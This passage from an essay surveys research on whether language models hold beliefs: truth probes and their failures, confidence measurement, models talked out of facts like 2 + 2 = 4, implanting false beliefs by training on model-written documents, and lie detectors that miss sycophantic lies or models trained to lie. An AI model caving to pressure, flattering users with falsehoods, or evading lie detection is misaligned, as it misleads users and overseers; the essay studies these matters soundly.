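This is largest when x = p, so she does best by being honest. The method doesn't work on a model, which can't collect the money and may not want it. But researchers can examine and alter every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a brain. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) therefore proposes looking inside the model for a state that marks a claim as true or false, and sets four conditions the state must meet to count as a belief.

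The first is accuracy. The markers should mostly be right about claims we would expect the model to get right, such as settled facts that appear often in its training text. Otherwise, they couldn't help explain why the model does so well.

Coherence requires the markers to be consistent with one another. A model that marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true, and the denial of either as false. Researchers can check this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer won't be confident that it is both even and odd.

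Uniformity means that one method of reading the markers should work for every subject, from geography to arithmetic. Use means that the model must rely on the markers to produce its answers. If researchers switch the model's marker for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, and the model then recommends a newspaper to someone going out in the rain, it was probably using the marker.

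Each condition comes in degrees, and none is enough alone. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, which are usually also easy to verify online and accepted by most people in the West. A state that marked either of these properties would look just like one that marked truth, and it would also be fairly coherent. Use is hard to test because a belief's effect depends on the model's goals. For example, true beliefs help an honest speaker and a liar equally but lead them to say opposite things.

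Uniformity is the least convincing of the four conditions for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic because it makes the markers useful to the people who study them. Nobody has shown that human brains mark truths about cities the same way they mark truths about numbers, yet we don't doubt that people have beliefs about both. A model without uniform markers might also have beliefs that are hard to find.

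### Probes that failed on the word "not"

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested two early attempts to find such markers with probes. One had used only statements without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". On a set of common facts, the probes were right more than 80% of the time. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even if the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. Millière and Buckner report that probes did worse than chance on the negations of statements they had trained on. A probe that classifies "Penguins can fly" correctly but "Penguins cannot fly" incorrectly is not detecting what a model believes about penguins.

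Later work explains how this can happen in a model that does distinguish truth from falsehood. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, describe a method that Bürger and colleagues developed in 2024. Let τ be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let π be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The method treats the activations for a sentence, measured from their average, as roughly

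a ≈ τg + τπp,

where g is a direction that tracks truth in general and p is a direction whose meaning reverses when the sentence contains "not". An affirmative truth then lies at g + p, and a negated truth at g − p. A probe that has seen only affirmative sentences will tend to learn the direction g + p. Its score for a negated truth is

(g + p)·(g − p) = |g|² − |p|²,

which is negative whenever p is longer than g. The probe will then call negated truths false and negated falsehoods true, although the model has been tracking truth along g the whole time.

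A probe that learns the two directions separately avoids this mistake. *Truth is Universal* introduced this method and reports that it distinguishes simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detects more complex lies with 95% accuracy. Marks and Tegmark had already found, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), that probes generalise better when trained on statements together with their opposites. They also checked whether the probes were only detecting plausible text. Probes trained on how likely a text was, instead of whether it was true, did well on translations from Spanish, where likely sentences are nearly always true, but did worse than chance on sets of statements where the likely sentences tended to be false.

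The failure on negations is therefore no longer good evidence that models lack beliefs. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. Large models did well on accuracy, and their behavior changed reliably when the researchers shifted their activations along the directions found by the probes. Coherence was only moderate. The markers were uniform across topics if the probes had been trained on varied data.

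The probes work less well when a model's words and its markers might disagree, which is when the probes would be most informative. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on any one of five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B worked on the other four, but the probes missed sycophantic lies, in which a model agrees with a user's mistake. A probe trained on examples of every kind did well on all of them, so the model's activations did contain the information. *Did you lie?* reports that activation-based detectors also did much worse on models trained to lie than on models just told to lie. Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that models have stable beliefs but don't always voice them is therefore plausible, but hard to confirm in any particular case.

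Kaiser and Enderby tried to separate what models say from what they believe. They instructed models to answer "Yes" to every question, or "No" to every question, and trained probes to recover the true answer. They then asked models with up to 120 billion parameters whether they were conscious. The models consistently said no, and the probes gave no clear evidence that this was untruthful. Nobody has a verified answer to that question, so the result depends on the probes working uniformly across topics, as well for consciousness as for bruises and firearms, which were among the topics they were trained on.

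### Measuring confidence

Beliefs can be more or less confident, and Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street doubt that anyone can reliably measure a model's confidence. Millière and Buckner summarise Keeling and Street's objections to the three usual methods. A researcher can ask the model how sure it is, but the program picks the words of the reply partly at random. She can ask the same question many times and count how often each answer comes up, but the count depends on settings that the user controls. Or she can read the probability that the model assigns to a word such as "Burundi", but confidence is an attitude to a claim rather than to a word.

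To illustrate the second objection, suppose a model gives "Burundi" a probability of 0.7 and "Tanzania" 0.3. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favours likely words. At a temperature of 1, it picks "Burundi" 70% of the time. At 0.5, it squares both probabilities and rescales them, so it picks "Burundi" 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 84% of the time. At 0, it picks "Burundi" every time. The network is the same in all three cases, so these percentages can't all be its confidence.

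The third objection is more fundamental. A model can express the same claim as "Burundi", "It's Burundi" or "the country where Gitega is", and its probability is divided among these wordings. "Burundi" might also be likely for reasons unrelated to geography, for instance because the user has just mentioned the country. These are good reasons not to equate confidence with any one of the three measurements, but they don't show that there is no confidence to measure. A person's hesitation, her choice of words and the bets she accepts are all imperfect signs of how sure she is, and we learn more by combining them.

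### One belief behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) combined many such signs. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas. In one, the model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf and judged whether a certain player was the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, they asked for sixteen different outputs, including a probability, a rating, a practical decision and several bets.

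They then tried to explain all sixteen with a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, their equation is

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β logit(z), with β > 0,

where the logit of a probability q is log(q/(1 − q)). In words, the more strongly the model believes something, the more likely it is to act on it. If the model has no consistent belief about a patient, no value of z will fit all of its answers. If it does have one, an observer should be able to estimate z from some answers and predict the rest.

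The observer could predict the most capable models' answers. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. They remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation in two areas and applied it in the third. Less capable models were much less predictable. The best models also reported their beliefs well, since their answer to one question about probability was over 90% as predictive as all their other answers combined. This weakens Keeling and Street's first objection, because a report can be noisy and still be a good measurement.

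Smolin and Wilder also presented the same decision in different ways. A bet that wins two dollars if a player is the werewolf and loses one dollar otherwise is worth taking if the chance that he is the werewolf is above one in three. Accusing him is worthwhile above the same threshold if missing the werewolf is twice as bad as accusing an innocent player. Weaker models often bet only at a higher probability, but the strongest models treated the versions almost alike.

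People are not very consistent either. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of participants chose a health programme that would save 200 out of 600 people over a gamble with the same average result. When the researchers described the same programme as one in which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. We don't conclude that the participants had no beliefs about the programme. Wilder argues in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that we need some standard of rationality to attribute beliefs, because any behaviour is rational given strange enough beliefs and desires, but that people never fully meet that standard.

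This is good evidence of belief for an interpretationist and fairly good evidence for a dispositionalist. A representationalist will want to know what produces the pattern, because a simple kidney-risk calculator could compute one number and print it in sixteen formats. Its answers would fit the equation perfectly, but hardly anyone would say it believed the patient was ill. The models differ from the calculator because nobody programmed the sixteen formats and the same system also makes judgements about werewolves. Still, these were all single decisions about cases the model had just been given, and nobody tried to get the model to revise them.

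### Talking a model out of arithmetic

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether language models have core beliefs. They define a core belief as one that so many other beliefs depend on that people protect it even when they can't answer an argument against it. They chose five candidates: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, in five fresh conversations for each claim.

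The researchers used four kinds of pressure, none of which included evidence about the claim. They appealed to friendship, argued that a model has no real knowledge because it only repeats its training data, turned its earlier concessions against it, and criticised its style of arguing. Every model eventually endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement. The older models usually took three to eight turns. Some accepted that Barcelona was the capital of Spain after agreeing that friends should trust each other. Newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 often resisted appeals to friendship but gave way to sceptical arguments. A model would first concede that its confidence was only a product of its training data, then that this applied to every claim, and finally that it couldn't rule out the false one.

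Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models treated these claims as positions to defend with arguments, and withdrew them when they had no arguments left. Their results show that this can happen, but not how often, because they counted a claim as lost if a model gave it up in just one of the five conversations. They also didn't separate models that endorsed a falsehood from those that suspended judgement. A philosophy student who can't answer Descartes may write that she doesn't know whether she has hands, but go on using them. Similarly, if a model suspended judgement about the shape of the Earth but still planned flights around a globe, a dispositionalist would say that it still believed the Earth was round. Sokol and colleagues suggest checking whether a model's internal representation of a claim changes when the model withdraws it, which would help a representationalist decide whether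 the model had stopped believing it.

The researchers didn't put people through the same conversations, so any comparison has to rely on other experiments. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth in length, after a group of his assistants had all given the same wrong answer. About three-quarters of the participants agreed with the group at least once. If a single lapse were enough to rule out a stable belief, most of them had no stable belief about lines they could see. Many said afterwards that they had only wanted to avoid standing out, and a model that has learned to please its users may be doing something similar.

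People and models probably still differ in one way. A person who can't answer a sceptic usually says that something must be wrong with the argument, and Sokol and colleagues report that no model said this at the point where it gave in. This is partly true by definition, since a model that said it would not have given in. But it is still remarkable that all sixteen models could be made to give in on claims as basic as 2 + 2 = 4. Someone who was confident of that and knew why would have an excellent reason to reject any argument against it.

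### Implanting a false belief

Researchers can also change a model's weights, which pressure in a conversation does not do, and then test whether they have changed a belief or only a habit of speech. Slocum and colleagues (2025) did this with several methods in *Believe It or Not*. The most effective was to have a language model write many documents that took a false claim for granted, and then train the target model on them.

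Three tests measured how deeply the model had absorbed the claim. The first was whether the claim affected its answers to related questions, including rough numerical estimates several steps away from anything in the documents. The second was whether the model stood by the claim when challenged or told to examine its own beliefs critically. The third was whether probes found the same internal marks of truth for the claim as for facts the model had learned in the ordinary way. Telling the model to accept the claim did badly on these tests, as did directly editing a few of its weights. When the model was trained on documents, the false claim often passed all three tests and behaved much like genuine knowledge.

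The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic facts. A model might repeat such a claim, but it dropped the claim much more easily when challenged, and probes could distinguish the claim from things the model had learned normally. This is some evidence of the protection that Sokol and colleagues looked for and didn't find. If a new claim doesn't fit with much of what is already in the weights, even many documents may fail to establish it properly. Basic facts may therefore be hard to change through further training, though a clever user may still easily talk the model out of them.

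People can acquire false beliefs by reading many documents that agree with each other, and we call these beliefs because of what they lead people to infer and defend. So a model's states could still be beliefs even if, as a critic could object, the experiments show how easily they can be manufactured. The better objection is that a model could pass the tests without having goals, which both interpretationists and representationalists such as Fodor think a believer needs. The tests show only that a claim is connected to other claims in the way a belief would be.

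### The weights, the conversation or the character

If a chatbot has beliefs, it isn't obvious what part of the system they belong to. When Alice and Bob use the same chatbot, they share one set of weights but have separate conversations, and they may have asked it to play different parts. If it tells Alice that the Earth is round but agrees with Bob that it is flat, the weights seem to hold contradictory beliefs, while each conversation seems consistent.

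Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's beliefs have in common across conversations. They had a model reason about the same case five separate times and asked it for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning explained roughly half of the variation in the answers. They would have explained none of it if the belief depended only on the weights and the case, and almost all of it if the belief depended only on the reasoning. Answers from one conversation helped to predict decisions in another, but usually less well than answers from the same conversation did. These models' beliefs about a case came partly from the weights and partly from what they had just written.

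Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, argue that we should think of a chatbot as playing a character. They illustrate this with a guessing game. The chatbot says that it has thought of an object, and the user asks yes-or-no questions until she gives up and asks what it was. If she regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. A person would have had one object in mind from the start, but the chatbot seems to have kept open every possibility consistent with the conversation. Shanahan and his colleagues think that it does the same with characters. On this view, the assistant's beliefs are like Hamlet's, in that we can say Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer without thinking that anyone actually holds that belief.

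The game is good evidence that the chatbot had not chosen an object, but the result doesn't apply to every question. A good model will say that Burundi lies south of Rwanda however many times the user regenerates the answer. Shanahan and his colleagues can explain this by distinguishing a character who makes things up from one who sincerely repeats what is encoded in the weights. On this account, the character's geography is only as good as the information in the weights, just as Sherlock Holmes knows only the chemistry that Conan Doyle could put on the page. But unlike Hamlet, who has no beliefs about Burundi that could help a traveller, the assistant gives answers that do help her.

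An actor who plays a flat-earther still believes that the Earth is round, and a model playing a character might likewise keep a belief that the character lacks. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight probes on a persona that states falsehoods. If a probe shows that the model still represents those statements as false, something other than the character seems to hold that belief. Failure would be harder to interpret, because a probe trained on bare factual statements can do poorly on any conversation, whatever the model believes. There is also evidence that a character can affect a model's representations as well as its words. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that probes for ordinary truth detect sycophantic falsehoods much better in base models than in the chatbots built from them, apparently because training a model to be an assistant changes how it represents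 these falsehoods.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers considers candidates for what a user is talking to. To avoid settling whether models have minds, he speaks of quasi-beliefs, which a system has if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. The physical computer is a poor candidate because a company may process successive messages on different machines, and one machine serves many users at once. The weights are also a poor candidate because they are used in thousands of conversations that contradict one another. Chalmers favours something tied to the individual conversation, roughly the model as it runs during that exchange. He also resists comparing the assistant to a character played by an actor. If training has given the assistant lasting dispositions to be helpful and to say that Burundi is south of Rwanda, it really has those dispositions,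 and there need not be a separate performer playing the part.

Goldstein and Levinstein's first reply to the problem of instability is to count each conversation as a separate believer, which resolves the case of Alice and Bob. But we shouldn't be able to remove every contradiction by adding another believer, so the reply helps only if each conversation is itself fairly stable. Sokol and colleagues produced their reversals inside single conversations. Smolin and Wilder's results are more favourable to the reply, because a conversation's answers about a case were usually consistent in their experiment. Conversations may therefore have beliefs about many ordinary matters but lose them under determined pressure.

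Having several candidates for the knower doesn't show that there is none, though a critic might argue instead that knowledge always belongs to someone, and that where we can't say who, nobody knows anything. It is unclear exactly which rocks belong to Kilimanjaro, but there is certainly a mountain there. We also attribute knowledge to groups with uncertain boundaries, as when we say that a company knew its product was dangerous, even though it would be hard to list the people who made this true. The critic has to rule out each candidate separately.

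Different beliefs could also belong to different candidates. If Alice tells the chatbot that her flight has moved to Thursday, only her conversation could know this, because no other conversation contains it. Burundi's location is in the weights, and nearly every conversation can use it, so it makes little difference which conversation we ask about. If Bob asks the chatbot to play a pirate, the pirate may believe that there is treasure under the bed, but only within the story.

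The critic's case is strongest when the candidate believers disagree about a claim. Suppose the claim that the Earth is flat has been accepted in Bob's conversation, while a probe shows that the model still represents it as false. A person in that position would be lying, pretending or deceiving herself, and we could usually find out which by watching what she did later. But Bob's conversation continues only if he returns to it, so there is often no later behaviour that would settle what it believed.

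## Would more scale or a different design remove the deficit?

If a chatbot retains nothing about a user after a conversation ends, its developers can give it a memory. They can also build a larger network, train it on more text or put it in a robot. The structural claim implies only that a better system of the same kind would still lack knowledge, so it leaves open whether some of these changes could remove the deficit. Critics therefore have to say which changes would improve the system without making it a different kind of system.

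Computer scientists can describe quite precisely what scale does for a language model. Gomes and Shyam give a scaling law, on which the error in predicting unseen text is

L(N, D) = [(Nc/N)^(αN/αD) + Dc/D]^αD,

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to measurements. If there is plenty of text, this reduces to (Nc/N)^αN. Kaplan and colleagues estimated αN at about 0.076 in 2020, so doubling the size of the network would cut the error by about 5%. Gomes and Shyam point out that the law doesn't predict how well a model will reason. It doesn't predict whether a model will know anything either. Scale could supply a missing condition for knowledge only if better prediction brought that condition with it.

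### Does a base model only continue text?

A base model will probably complete "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and it will complete "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". Armstrong was real and Frodo is fictional, but Shanahan argues that the model does the same thing in both cases, which is to produce a likely continuation. He concludes that the model has no notion of truth. A larger model would produce likelier continuations, but it would still only be continuing text.

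The main reply is that this argument commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, which confuses how a network was trained with what it does. The difference between Armstrong and Frodo affects how texts continue. Newspapers report Armstrong's death but not Frodo's, and an essay on Frodo may go on to discuss Tolkien's drafts. A network that kept track of which people were real would therefore make better predictions. Its output would still be a continuation, but something inside the network would distinguish fact from fiction.

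Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, call it "Justaism" to dismiss models as "just" next-token predictors without saying which critical capacity they lack. Shanahan does name one, since he thinks a bare model cannot compare its words with anything outside them. Gomes and Shyam answer that knowledge doesn't need direct contact with its object, because we can use what we already know as evidence for more. Most of us know about quarks this way, but applying this answer to a model assumes that the model can take in a text as evidence, which is part of what the critics deny.

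One of Shanahan's own thought experiments helps the other side. He imagines an astronomical number of raters training a network from scratch by approving the rare bits of its random output that make sense. After a very long time, it would behave much like an ordinary language model. Shanahan infers that the finished model matters more than how it was trained. If so, we have to examine the model itself to settle what it lacks, and can't rely on a description of its training.

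In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says that readers misunderstood him, and he rejects the view that a chatbot is merely a next-token predictor and so can't have beliefs. His concern is when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he thinks it applies most naturally to creatures that find things out and change what they do as a result. For example, someone says "That pot. Look", and another person walks over, looks inside and reports that it is empty. A bare model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. A chatbot is a little closer to the person who checks the pot, a system that can see pictures, fetch web pages or run code is closer still, and a robot is closest. On his view, the deficit depends on how the whole system is organised, so adding the right parts might remove it, but enlarging the bare model wouldn't.

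### Sarma's argument from a single score

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma 2026) defends a much stricter limit, that language models trained on human ratings can't answer to norms. Unlike a rule against something specific, such as printing a certain word, a norm such as not asserting what one has no evidence for also covers situations nobody has thought of. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked it whether the decisions were real, and it had said yes. Sarma thinks they treated ChatGPT as a witness, who has a duty not to testify without grounds, when it was like a recording, which can only be accurate or inaccurate. If knowledge belongs in the space of reasons, as Sellars thought, something that can't answer to this norm can't know anything.

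The argument has five steps:

1. A system that answers to norms must treat some things as forbidden, not merely costly, and so never trade them off against other benefits.
2. It must also have a check that halts whatever it is doing when it is about to cross such a line.
3. Training on ratings compresses accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else that raters care about into a single score, which makes each of them tradeable against the rest.
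4. A system that always selects the highest-scoring output never halts. If one option scores badly, it moves on to the next.
5. So no system trained in this way can answer to norms, whatever its size.

Sarma calls the first requirement "incommensurability" and the second "apophatic responsiveness". The check can't be part of the system's reasoning, because a system whose reasoning has gone wrong can't rely on that reasoning to find the fault. A second monitor would need a third to watch it, and so on. Sarma compares the check to the pain that makes someone pull her hand off a hot stove before she thinks. Sarma argues that more training can't provide such a check because it only adjusts the scores: "You cannot scale your way out of argmax", the operation that picks the highest-scoring option.

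Even if all five steps were right, it wouldn't follow that models know nothing. A witness who would lie for a large enough bribe trades truth for money, but she still knows who committed the murder. Sarma would say that the witness could have refused the bribe and failed to, whereas a model has no such ability. That may be a difference in integrity, but it's hard to see how it affects what either knows.

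The third step is also too quick. In Sarma's example, accuracy adds 100 to the score and user satisfaction usually adds 10, so the system will sacrifice accuracy as soon as doing so yields 101 units of satisfaction. But that can happen only if satisfaction can rise that high. Suppose the score is

R = 100a + s,

where a is 1 for an accurate answer and 0 for an inaccurate one, and s, for satisfaction, lies between 0 and 10. Every accurate answer then scores at least 100 and every inaccurate one at most 10, so no amount of flattery can make up for a falsehood. A single score can express a strict priority if there is a limit on everything that ranks lower.

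The trade-off returns when it is uncertain whether an answer is true. An answer that is accurate with probability q has an expected score of 100q + s, so a delightful answer that is 95% likely to be true can have an expected score of 105, which beats a dull answer that is certain to be true. Sarma is right that a system maximizing a single score will accept a small risk of falsehood in exchange for a benefit. But people do the same whenever they say something they aren't certain of, and a norm against any such risk would forbid nearly all assertion.

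### From training to running

Sarma's argument depends most on the claim that maximising a score determines everything that happens inside a finished model. But the score only adjusts the weights during training. When the chatbot later answers Alice, nobody scores the answer. The probabilities the network gives to possible next tokens are not rewards, even though past rewards helped shape them.

There is a mathematical connection between the two that Sarma could use. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from the model they started with. A formula that Rafailov and colleagues made well known in 2023 says that the ideal result of such training gives answer y to question x the probability

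π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the original model, r is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If training were perfect, we could work out the rewards from the finished model's probabilities, apart from a constant for each question, and describe the model as if it were weighing them. But this describes the model's output. It doesn't tell us what mechanism inside the network produces that output.

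Suppose an engineer trains a small network to drive a simulated train, with one point for every kilometre and a loss of 1,000 points for passing a red signal. The network might learn to cut the power whenever it detects a red signal, without comparing the penalty with the points it could gain by continuing, even though the score counts both. If some of the simulated journeys had offered 2,000 points for passing a red signal, training would have favoured a mechanism that compared the reward with the penalty. The kind of mechanism that a single score produces therefore depends on the cases that come up in training, and finding out which kind a chatbot has requires looking inside it.

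Sarma offers jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, as evidence that models only ever weigh things up. Sarma thinks a jailbreak works by making compliance score higher than refusal. Some jailbreaks may work that way, but in others the model may fail to recognise a forbidden request. Similarly, a guard who lets in a burglar dressed as a plumber has failed to recognise the burglar, rather than weighed security against something else.

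Sarma also holds that outside observation can show that a system lacks the halting check, but never that it has one. Sarma counts giving in under pressure as a lapse when a person who could have held firm does it, but as a sign that a model never could have held firm when a model does it. The same behaviour can't justify both conclusions by itself, so the difference has to come from the argument about training.

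That argument seems to apply to people as well. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, a single measure that trades food, safety and honesty against one another. Sarma replies, drawing on the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, that evolution produced creatures that carry out their adaptations rather than maximise their descendants from moment to moment, so human brains run by their own internal logic. This is a good reply, but it applies equally to networks, since Othello-GPT doesn't compute its training error before it predicts a move.

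Training still determines more of a model than evolution does of a brain. Training adjusts every weight in response to the score, whereas the human genome has about three billion letters and can't specify each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. However, learning determines much of what the genome leaves open, and brains learn partly from reward signals of their own. It would also be surprising if people could answer to norms only because evolution had left some of their wiring unspecified.

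Sarma leaves open whether a different design could answer to norms, and treats the status of a system that combines a trained network with another component as an empirical question. One candidate for that component is a watchdog timer, a device in many machines that restarts a program when it hangs, without diagnosing the fault. Sarma uses it to illustrate the missing check but requires the check to be part of the system, not imposed from outside. That requirement is hard to apply even to people, because the reflex that pulls a hand off a stove runs through the spinal cord, outside the part of the nervous system that deliberates.

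### What a transformer can't compute in one pass

Some limits on transformers follow from the design of the network. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a model reads a long list of shuffles and has to say where the ball ends up. One quick method is to combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 shuffles and 20 rounds for about a million. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many it can do in one pass. Adding layers lets it handle longer lists, but if a widely held assumption in complexity theory is correct, no method lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers handle lists of every length in one pass.

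Writing out the steps lifts this limit. If the model writes down where the cups are after each shuffle, it only has to apply one shuffle at a time, which is easy to do in a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that transformers that can write a number of intermediate steps polynomial in the problem's length can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

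These theorems give little support to the structural claim. They are about problems with many dependent steps, and a model doesn't need many steps to answer a question about where Burundi is. People can't follow a thousand shuffles at a glance either, so they use pencil and paper.

### The reversal curse

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues found a failure that looked more damaging, which they called the reversal curse. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. It seemed to know that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, for example, but often couldn't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. The researchers also trained models on invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". When asked who had composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models gave the right name no higher probability than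 a random one.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the failure more carefully. A model learns that A has relation R to B but can't use the inverse relation, R⁻¹, to get from B back to A. If R is "has as mother", R⁻¹ is "has as child". Just swapping the two names isn't a fair test, because some true sentences become false when reversed. For example, all dogs are mammals, but not all mammals are dogs.

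Ishita (2026), in *The Ontic-Epistemic Distinction*, takes the reversal curse as a sign that models learn one-way associations between words instead of grasping how things are related. Someone who knows that Alice's husband is Bob can normally say who Bob's wife is. To the objection that newer models handle the example of Tom Cruise and his mother well, Ishita replies that their training text may have contained the fact in both directions. That is a fair point about famous people, so the invented facts are better evidence. Ishita also cites a plateau on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about coloured grids, but the plateau had ended by December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored about 76% on the original version.

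Berglund and colleagues also found that models could reverse a fact if it was in the conversation, which makes the curse look less like a failure of logic. The models could apply the rule, but they couldn't retrieve the fact from their weights when prompted in the opposite order from training. People who have learned French words from flashcards by reading the French side first often have similar trouble going from English to French.

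How models learn explains much of this. To predict the end of "Alice's husband is Bob", the network has to get from Alice to Bob, and nothing in that sentence trains it to get from Bob to Alice. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, note that much earlier research treated the reversal curse as an inherent limit of models that predict text from left to right. They kept such models but changed the training data, and proved that even a one-layer transformer can then overcome the curse. With the new data, a pretrained model with a billion weights succeeded on 50% of reversals, compared with almost none when trained only on the forward facts. Changing how a model generates text can also help. Masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in blanks anywhere in a text, are less prone to the curse.

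Models that pass reversal tests may not have a single grasp of the fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods in which a model learns to predict in both directions. Models improved at reversals only if they had been explicitly trained to predict the name at the start of the fact. The researchers found little evidence inside the models of one representation that served both directions. The models seemed to store "Alice's husband is Bob" and "Bob's wife is Alice" as separate entries.

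This is the best evidence for Ishita's view, since a model with two entries hasn't understood that they describe one marriage. It also matters for tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, which requires a common cause behind related answers. But a person who memorised both sentences separately would still know both, even if she didn't see how they were connected and so couldn't infer the second from the first. The remedies so far have changed the data, the training objective or the order in which a model fills in words, so the curse is evidence about one way of storing facts and doesn't show that a network can't know them.

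### Easy questions, many times over

A newer test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), measures whether models can be right every time. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and reached 100% with several chances at a family. When they had to get all four variants right on repeated attempts, they averaged 85.8%.

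Part of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, gets four questions in a row right about 89% of the time and sixteen in a row about 61%. People would also do worse on such a measure than on a single try. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong, so the scores understate how reliable models are on easy questions in general. A 97% success rate is still far above what reliabilism requires.

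The variation between models is evidence against blaming the deficit on their common design. The gap between what a model could do with several chances and what it did consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. A fixed defect of language models should not be ten times larger in some of them than in others. The gap is narrower in better models, as one would expect if it reflected capability.

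Most of the remaining errors involve pictures, with visual perception accounting for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 31% came from misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% from miscounting objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. That makes sense if the system loses a detail, such as a mug in the picture, before it starts to reason, because more reasoning can't recover it.

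Models did worse on two other tests. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 questions, the best of eight models solved 65.6% within three tries, and no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six mid-2026 models on tasks such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 (10.6%), while three people averaged 96.1%. Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, though it was excellent at reasoning and programming.

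This looks like a real weakness in how current systems see, and their design may well be at fault. But poor eyesight doesn't stop anyone from being a knower. A short-sighted mathematician who miscounts the mugs on a table still knows her theorems, even though she doesn't know how many mugs there are.

### Memory, further learning and bodies

A chatbot that keeps notes between conversations can remember Alice's correction about Burundi when she returns. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that notes like these can be part of what someone believes. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down a museum's address and looks it up when he needs it. They thought Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he opens his notebook, because he relies on it as other people rely on memory. If they are right, something stored in a file could still count as a chatbot's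 belief. But Otto was already a believer before he bought the notebook, and critics doubt that a chatbot is one. The chatbot also usually uses Alice's notes only in conversations with her, so it may still repeat the mistake to Bob.

A change to the weights would reach Bob too, and Shanahan's example of a system that corrects itself from trustworthy sources would work this way. An editing method from Meng and colleagues in 2022 could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, including in other sentences about the tower. Slocum and colleagues found that training on many new documents usually changes more of a model's related answers than editing does. A system that kept learning this way could give up a claim when the evidence went against it, as Helton requires of a believer.

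The difficulty is keeping what the network has already learned. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network to add one to various numbers and then taught it to add two. It quickly lost the ability to add one. Developers can reduce this forgetting by mixing old material with the new, but most still train a model, fix its weights and later replace it with another version. This limitation comes from current training methods and from how companies choose to run their models, and the structural arguments don't show that it must remain.

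Shanahan doesn't think that updating the weights would make a system just like Alice. Looking up Burundi changes more in her than a model of which words follow which, because she is an animal who shares a world with other speakers. Adding a camera helps only somewhat. A system trained on captioned pictures may say "dog" because it has detected a kennel, and it may be unable to tell from a single picture whether there is a dog inside, whereas a robot could go and look.

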